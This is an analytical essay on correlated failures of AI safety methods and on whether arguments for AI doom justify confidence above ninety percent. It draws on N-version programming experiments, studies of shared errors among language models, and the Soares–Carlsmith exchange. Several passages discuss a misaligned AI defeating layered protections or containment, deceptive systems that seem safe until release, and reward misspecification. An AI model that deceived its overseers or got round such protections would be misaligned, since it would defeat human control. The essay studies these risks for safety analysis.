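A company's culture can also weaken several safeguards at once. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists safety culture as one layer of protection, alongside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), information security and transparency. A company with a poor safety culture would probably neglect the other three.

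Cheap methods don't always share the same weaknesses. Representation engineering is cheap, and in the table it has few of the weaknesses of the feedback methods, so competition gives companies no reason to avoid it. Debate might become affordable if AI judges could replace people or if a small amount of it were enough. Dung and Mai also suggest that governments could fund the expensive methods, because public projects don't face the same commercial pressure. Technical failures would then no longer be tied to company failures, but success would depend on governments, whose competence Soares also doubts.

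### Programs written apart that fail together

Computer scientists have measured how often separately made safeguards fail together. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The technique depends on different teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

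Students at the universities of Virginia and California wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar signals and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and was then run on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

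Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, which suggests that some parts were harder for everyone.

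Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had examined only whether the failures were statistically independent. Several programs may still be better than one, but their result shows that nobody can calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Checking Dung and Mai's figure of one in ten billion directly, for example, would take tens of billions of trials.

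Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They had 23 language models, spread across five coding tools, each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent.

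Changing the tool or the programming language helped less than one might hope. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. Of the 158 pairs of these programs that came from different tools, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the programs shared one geometric mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points. The programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger.

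Combining programs still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 percent of groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and much of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst group still failed 419 times. If the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed less than once in a million tests.

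The experiment covers one small problem with a clear right answer, whereas alignment has no reference program to check against. Other work on code suggests the same conclusion, though. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding by Nogueira and colleagues that combining language models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if failures were independent.

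### Language models that make the same mistakes

Several alignment methods use one AI system to judge or train another, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

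Random guessing is a low standard for comparison, because test writers often choose wrong answers that look plausible. The differences between models are more informative. When models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even if their companies and designs differed. If that trend continues, the most capable systems will also be the least useful for checking one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that different companies' models may be alike because the companies train on overlapping public text, adapt the same underlying models and test against the same benchmarks.

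Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own mistakes. The effect was stronger when the two models came from the same company. Learning from AI feedback could fail in the same way, because the rating system could reward errors it shares with the system in training.

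Shared errors reduce the value of asking many models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many independent answers N correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two:

N effective = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones. The study tried to make the errors less alike by telling a model to approach the same problem in different ways, but this didn't help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, thirty estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones, and no number would be worth more than about 1.7.

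Majority votes have a similar limit. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, gives a formula for the error rate that remains however many models vote. If each model is wrong 10 percent of the time and half of the variation behind the errors is shared by all of them, the majority will still be wrong about 3.5 percent of the time.

Whether shared errors make a group of models fail depends on how the models work together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right.

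All the models were wrong together on only 1.6 percent of the questions, which favors a safeguard that stops an AI system whenever any one checker objects. Such a safeguard would also stop the system whenever a single checker objected by mistake, which would raise the safety tax. Even 1.6 percent is far higher than it would be if the models' errors were independent. If 15 independent models were each wrong half the time, they would all be wrong on about 0.003 percent of the questions.

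These studies measure how models answer test questions, but nobody has measured how alignment methods fail together. The studies are most relevant to learning from AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and debate, which rely on AI systems to supervise or check one another. They are less relevant to representation engineering, which doesn't need a second model to evaluate the first.

### An opponent that can't see every layer

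In 2023, one alignment researcher argued for using many overlapping safety methods. He thought people wrongly assumed that alignment has a single solution and that humanity is certainly doomed without it. Engineers and computer security experts rely on safety margins and overlapping protections. They don't build indestructible bridges, and they rarely prove that a system is secure. He proposed combining three kinds of method: aligning an AI system's goals, limiting its abilities and containing it in case it is hostile. If the methods failed independently, each one added would make it much less likely that an AI could get past them all.

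He recognised that assuming independence was too optimistic, because a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might break every protection at once, making the failures almost perfectly correlated. But he thought two things would prevent this. The AI wouldn't know exactly which protections were in place, and if its makers were careful, it couldn't find out without setting off an alarm. Limits on its computing power or memory would also leave it less able to attack the other protections.

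Secrecy gives defenders an advantage because an attacker who must guess will sometimes guess wrong. That advantage may shrink, since AI systems learn from public text, which includes research on safety methods. An alarm also helps only if people respond to it, which is part of what the competence premise puts in doubt. Secrecy doesn't prevent failures that happen without an attacker. Knight and Leveson's programs failed together because students found the same parts of a problem difficult, and researchers who share training, tools and assumptions could overlook the same flaw in several alignment methods.

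Limiting an AI's abilities is the better reason to expect that failures are not fully correlated, because it weakens a common cause of failure. Suppose a misaligned system has a 20 percent chance of being able to defeat every protection, and that otherwise each of five protections fails 10 percent of the time, independently. All five then fail about 20 percent of the time, and adding a hundred more would hardly change that. If limits on the system's abilities cut the 20 percent chance to 5 percent, the chance that all five fail would also fall to about 5 percent.

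Limits on a system's capability have a high safety tax, since a less capable system is worth less to its owner. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of building only systems as capable as those of 2010, which would prevent a catastrophe, but too many developers would have strong reasons to go further. Companies will therefore be tempted to add protections with a low safety tax and avoid the limits that would keep a system from becoming capable enough to defeat all those protections.

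## Whether the argument supports confidence above ninety percent

Soares lists sixteen requirements for survival, but most of his confidence comes from the single judgement that incompetent institutions will fail at nearly all of them. If that judgement is right, the full list adds little to the argument, because an incompetent world would rarely meet even the first three requirements.

A longer list also lowers survival in a competent world, but it can't remove more survival than competence had to offer. Suppose the world has a 10 percent chance of being competent, and an incompetent world survives 2 percent of the time. Even if a competent world were certain to survive, doom would be about 88 percent likely, and no list could raise that above about 98 percent. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how likely competence is and on what happens in each kind of world:

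P(survival) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the chance that the world is competent, a is the chance of survival if it is, and b is the chance of survival if it isn't. The argument gets from correlated failures to near-certain doom by claiming that q is small and b is close to zero. Correlation lets one judgement about competence replace sixteen judgements about separate requirements, but it doesn't determine q or b.

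### Where Soares still sees hope

Soares said he still had some hope because he might be wrong about humanity's competence, his whole model might be wrong, or humanity might narrowly get through even if he was right about both.

He meant competence in the near future, so this hope, which is q × a in the formula, includes the chance that institutions improve. One reader proposed trying to make humanity better at policy, deployment and coordination, and thought people would become more able to do this as AGI came closer. The reader guessed that Soares would disagree because a language model that made sound scientific arguments on social media wouldn't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

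The chance of a narrow success is (1 − q) × b, which Soares called "teeny". In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the example of an AI that follows a rigid routine, much as some insects do. It might design molecular machines capable of saving the world without the general ability to plan that would make it dangerous. Soares didn't expect this to be feasible, but it was among the least unlikely good outcomes he could name. Apart from the chance of more time, he placed most of his hope in a surprise he hadn't thought of.

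The formula assumes his model is correct, so the estimate has to account separately for the possibility that the whole model is wrong.

### How unlikely competence has to be

Doom is more than 90 percent likely when survival is less than 10 percent likely, which requires

q < (0.10 − b) / (a − b)

If a competent world would survive 80 percent of the time and an incompetent one 2 percent, q must be below about 10 percent. If a competent world would survive only half the time, q can be as high as about 17 percent. The table gives the limit on q for a wider range of opinions:

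| Survival in a competent world | Incompetent world survives 0% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 29% | 20% | 9% | impossible |
| 50% | 20% | 17% | 11% | 5% | impossible |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 7% | 3% | impossible |

The limit depends most on the chance of survival in the incompetent world. When q is 10 percent, that world is nine times as likely as the competent one, so an extra point of survival there counts nine times as much. If one person puts survival in the competent world at 50 percent and another puts it at 80, but they agree on everything else, their estimates of doom differ by only three points. Raising survival in the incompetent world from 2 to about 5 percent changes the estimate by the same amount.

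If the chance of survival is 80 percent in competent worlds and 2 percent in incompetent ones, a probability of doom above 95 percent requires q to be below 4 percent. No value of q puts the probability of doom above 99 percent, because 2 percent of the incompetent worlds survive.

Only a fairly one-sided record brings q down to 10 percent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and thinks competent institutions fail 40 percent of hard tests and incompetent ones fail 70 percent. Each failure then multiplies the odds of incompetence by 1.75, so four independent failures bring q just below 10 percent. One success halves those odds and brings q back to about 18 percent. Doom would then exceed 90 percent only if a competent world survived less than half the time. The real record of recent years is mixed, so a reader who puts q below 10 percent must have started with a low opinion of institutions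 or think the successes are weak evidence about AI.

### What competence can't change

Carlsmith's strongest objection here is that competence can't change how hard alignment is. This matters for the chance of survival in the incompetent world. He gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems do what developers train them to do. Systems then wouldn't tend to develop dangerous long-range goals, and training could discourage power-seeking even if it captured human values imperfectly.

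Let e be the chance that alignment is easy enough for careless developers to succeed. In those futures misaligned AI doesn't destroy humanity, whatever its institutions are like, so

P(doom) ≤ 1 − e

If e, the chance that alignment is easy enough for humanity to survive even when institutions fail, is 10 percent, doom can't be more than 90 percent likely, even for someone who is certain that every institution will fail. Survival in the incompetent world is at least as likely as e, so anybody who puts it at 2 percent has already assumed that e is at most 2 percent. No evidence about pandemics or company promises can justify that assumption.

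Pessimists can reasonably define "easy" strictly. If a single rogue system could destroy humanity, as Harms suggested, then even the most careless developer must succeed. Someone might think ordinary training has a 30 percent chance of working for a typical company and still put e much lower.

Soares replied that the argument only requires alignment to be too hard to solve in the time available. He compared hoping that it will be easy to a programmer hoping that new code will have no bugs. On this view, institutions still matter because they affect how much time researchers get.

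Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that alignment needs almost no special work, a 30 percent chance that it needs two years and a 60 percent chance that it needs ten. An incompetent world allows six months for the work, and a competent one allows five years. The incompetent world then has a 10 percent chance of survival, and the competent one has a 40 percent chance. If q, the probability that the world is competent, is 10 percent, doom is 87 percent likely. If seven points then move from "almost no special work" to "two years", the competent world's chance of survival stays at 40 percent, but the incompetent world's falls to 3 percent, and doom becomes 93 percent likely. The estimate rises above 90 percent because of a technical judgement about the easiest cases, with no change of opinion about institutions.

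### What could link the premises

Carlsmith looked for common causes that might connect the separate premises. His main candidates were general incompetence, a fast or concentrated takeoff (a rapid rise in AI abilities, perhaps controlled by a few actors), and the idea that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

A reader who finds Yudkowsky right about institutions has some reason to trust him about alignment, so the reader's opinions about the two could be connected even though his being right wouldn't cause alignment to be hard or institutions to fail. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is generally right. If he is, hard alignment and institutional failure each have a 95 percent chance; otherwise, each has a 40 percent chance. The reader then initially gives hard alignment a 67.5 percent chance. Learning that institutions fail raises it to about 79 percent, well short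 of what a 90 percent estimate of doom requires.

Carlsmith also sketched a version of the argument that makes this trust explicit. The reader estimates how likely AGI is by 2070 and, given that it arrives, how likely MIRI is to be right about doom. If doom has a 95 percent chance when MIRI is right and a 10 percent chance otherwise, a reader must be about 94 percent sure that MIRI is right to reach 90 percent. This version accurately describes what many readers are doing, but it gives them no reason to trust MIRI that much.

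### The separate case that alignment is hard

To keep e at a few percent, a pessimist needs an argument about technology. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the usual one, which starts from two ways reinforcement learning goes wrong. Designers may reward the wrong thing. In a boat-racing game, one system collected points by steering in circles instead of winning the race. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. One system trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters kept collecting shields in places that had no monsters. Designers can't train a system on every situation it will face, and a deceptive system may appear safe until its makers release it. Soares adds an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced a species that invented condoms. If the worst failures appear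 only when a system is too powerful to stop, developers can't learn from them.

Bales and colleagues recommend reading such arguments as attempts to show that their conclusions are plausible, not that they are very probable. The boat and shield examples show that systems learn unintended goals, but researchers noticed both mistakes. To use such examples to justify a 2 percent chance that alignment is easy, a pessimist must show that almost every easy method would fail in far more capable systems, and that the failure would stay hidden.

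Carlsmith didn't find evolution especially strong evidence, because evolution wasn't intelligently trying to prevent this kind of failure and developers would be. Soares had considered that reply. He expected careful training to take time and to require some mastery of a system's inner workings, particularly if the results had to hold outside training. Bentham's Bulldog made a similar complaint in his January 2026 review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, arguing that the book relied on the evolution analogy and mostly ignored how training an AI differs from evolution. Harms answered that the book did give simple arguments alongside the analogy, but conceded that its main text had not fully explored those differences.

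One reader of the exchange between Soares and Carlsmith thought the pessimistic story might well be true, but couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95 percent sure of it. The arguments concerned systems that nobody knew how to build, and the reader had found no decisive argument that AI systems would very strongly tend to acquire the wrong goals. Another reader replied that optimists were making a bigger mistake about global coordination. That may be true, but it doesn't help estimate e, the chance of surviving without coordination.

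### Doubt about the argument itself

An argument can assign a 95 percent probability to doom and still be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues were writing about tiny risks, such as the risk that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, but they noted that the effect is symmetric, so doubt about an argument also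 lowers an extremely high estimate.

For an estimate near 90 percent, tiny error rates don't matter. A one in a thousand chance of a slip would change it by less than a tenth of a point. Only substantial doubt makes a difference, and the table gives the most doubt that is compatible with doom above 90 percent:

| Chance of doom if the argument is flawed | Argument gives 95% | Argument gives 99% |
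|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 10% |
| 30% | 8% | 13% |
| 50% | 11% | 18% |
| 70% | 20% | 31% |

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into those of theory, model and calculation. This argument's calculations are short and easy to check, although Cappelen and colleagues got the lower end of one of their ranges wrong. The model includes the list of requirements and the division into competent and incompetent worlds. The theory is the background picture of advanced AI as an agent that pursues goals and gains power to achieve them, and Carlsmith gave some probability to that picture being "misguided somehow". If someone thinks the theory has a 90 percent chance of being adequate, and that the model has a 90 percent chance of being adequate if the theory is, then the argument has about an 81 percent chance of being sound. If the chance of doom is 95 percent when the argument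 is sound and 50 percent when it isn't, the overall chance is about 86 percent.

The chance of doom if the argument is flawed therefore matters a great deal. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, explains that a flaw in an argument moves a person back towards the probability they held before hearing it. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, the sensible estimate moves back towards 50 percent, because the model was the only reason to favour the incumbent. Doubt about how a lottery works doesn't change the odds of an ordinary ticket, since a mistake is no more likely to favour one player than another.

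If Soares's argument is flawed, he and his critics disagree about what probability of catastrophe to fall back on. Soares would still give a high estimate because he believes most possible outcomes are ruinous. Someone who starts from humanity's record of surviving new technologies would give a low one, though that record can't include any technology that killed everyone. Neither starting point is neutral, and a reader who accepts Soares's has accepted much of his conclusion before considering the list.

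Alexander also gives the example of a creationist who calculated that the parts of a living cell had about a 1 in 10 to the power of 4,478,296 chance of assembling at random, and concluded that God must have made it. The arithmetic may have been right, but the calculation covered only one way life could have begun without God. Multiplying the probabilities on a long list of requirements for survival leads to the same mistake if humanity could survive without meeting them all. Alexander doesn't oppose high confidence in general, but he asks people to check that they haven't mistaken the probability inside one argument for the probability of the conclusion.

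Ord and colleagues observe that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt. If two independent arguments for doom each have a 20 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 4 percent. If half of each argument's chance of being flawed comes from flaws they share, the beta-factor formula raises this to about 11 percent. The arguments from institutions and from technical difficulty can't support each other in this way. They are parts of one case, since incompetent institutions cause doom only if alignment isn't easy. An independent argument would have to describe another route to doom, such as people gradually losing power as AI outcompetes them.

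Optimists should apply the same correction. Suppose each side's argument has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the probability of doom is 30 percent if it is. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6 percent then rises to about 8 percent, and an estimate of 95 percent falls to 82 percent. The correction changes the pessimist's estimate more, but the two estimates remain far apart.

### Small improvements in a hopeless project

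In his 2017 MIRI dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky replied to people who become a few percentage points more hopeful with each promising idea. Amber, an investor, worries about a company building drones to trade goods in poor countries, because its head, Mr. Topaz, doesn't take security seriously. She asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, because she thinks that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would do a lot of good.

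Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success and doesn't add percentage points. If the odds against the company are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might make it five times as likely to succeed, which still leaves them at 200,000 to 1. To the nearest tenth of a percent, the chance goes from 0.0 to 0.0. The same improvement would do much more for a better project:

| Starting chance of success | After multiplying the odds by five |
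|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 2% | 9% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |

The chance of success rises with effort along an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. If humanity is at the bottom of the curve, a slightly better law or a slightly more careful company will hardly change the chance of survival. Yudkowsky's explanation of why a project might be at the bottom resembles the competence premise. He argues that building a new system that must withstand clever attacks requires a leader who habitually looks for weak assumptions. Few people have this skill, and those who lack it can't recognise it in others, so a company without such a leader can't solve the problem by hiring an adviser.

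The curve describes the effect of effort from a given starting point, but it doesn't help find that point. Effort multiplies the odds, whereas uncertainty about the starting point requires averaging the probabilities. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that humanity's odds of survival are a million to one against and gives a 10 percent chance that they are even. The overall chance of survival is then 5 percent, almost all of it from the hopeful case. Effort that multiplies the odds by five in both cases raises it to about 8 percent.

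Coral's forecast is an example. She hasn't met Mr. Topaz, and she admits that Amber may have misrepresented him. The chance of that is surely much greater than one in a million, so she must be assuming that Amber's description is accurate when she gives odds of a million to one. Yudkowsky's curve is therefore a good answer to someone who expects modest reforms to rescue a doomed project, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that the project is doomed.

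Coral does warn against one misuse of such doubt. When success looks unlikely, Amber wants to assume that Coral is wrong about everything, because success would require it. Coral replies that doing this more than once is madness, because the probabilities of the unlikely assumptions multiply. Three independent assumptions with a 20 percent chance each have less than a 1 percent chance of all being true. But averaging over the hopeful cases, as in the example, avoids this mistake because it weights each case by its probability.

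### What MIRI asks readers to believe

Harms, replying to Bentham's Bulldog in early 2026, denied that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says people should be more than 90 percent sure. In his view, its thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and how confident a reader should be in that thesis is a separate question. He thinks a non-expert who finishes this short introductory book as pessimistic as its authors is probably making an error, because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident.

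This is a fair account of how evidence works, but if the public argument shouldn't take a newcomer above 90 percent, the rest of the authors' confidence must come from elsewhere. Harms says it comes from years of looking hard for solutions and finding none. How strongly that failure suggests alignment is very hard depends on how likely the search would have been to succeed if alignment were easier. Suppose the researchers had a 95 percent chance of failing if alignment is very hard and a 60 percent chance if it is only moderately hard. Someone who started at 70 percent for "very hard" should then move to about 79 percent.

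Outsiders find this kind of evidence hard to assess. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose own work critics have accused of endangering the world, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to answer. They chose the book because it came closest. If the book's authors base their confidence on experience that the book can't convey, refuting the book wouldn't refute their view, but reading it can't justify sharing their confidence either. A commenter asked Harms why the book had that title if it wasn't meant to convince people that the title was true.

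Harms thought Bentham's Bulldog was overconfident too. Bentham's Bulldog had written that the difficulty of predicting the future counts against extreme confidence in either direction, but his estimate of 2.6 percent was about half of what Harms took to be the median expert's. A commenter replied that Bentham's Bulldog had admitted to being very uncertain about his number, while Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to have little doubt about theirs. Under the formula of Ord and colleagues, the number should already reflect that uncertainty, and an optimist who takes it seriously should usually report a higher probability.

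Harms also said that he detests the habit of summing up the subject in a single probability of doom. The book predicts doom only if someone builds superintelligence with something like current methods, which Harms calls plausible, whereas Soares's 2022 estimate was unconditional. If superintelligence built this way had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, the total probability of doom by this route would exceed 90 percent only if the chance that someone builds it were above about 95 percent. If the chance that someone builds it were 85 percent, the total would be about 81 percent, so a reader could accept the book's thesis almost completely and still disagree with Soares's estimate.
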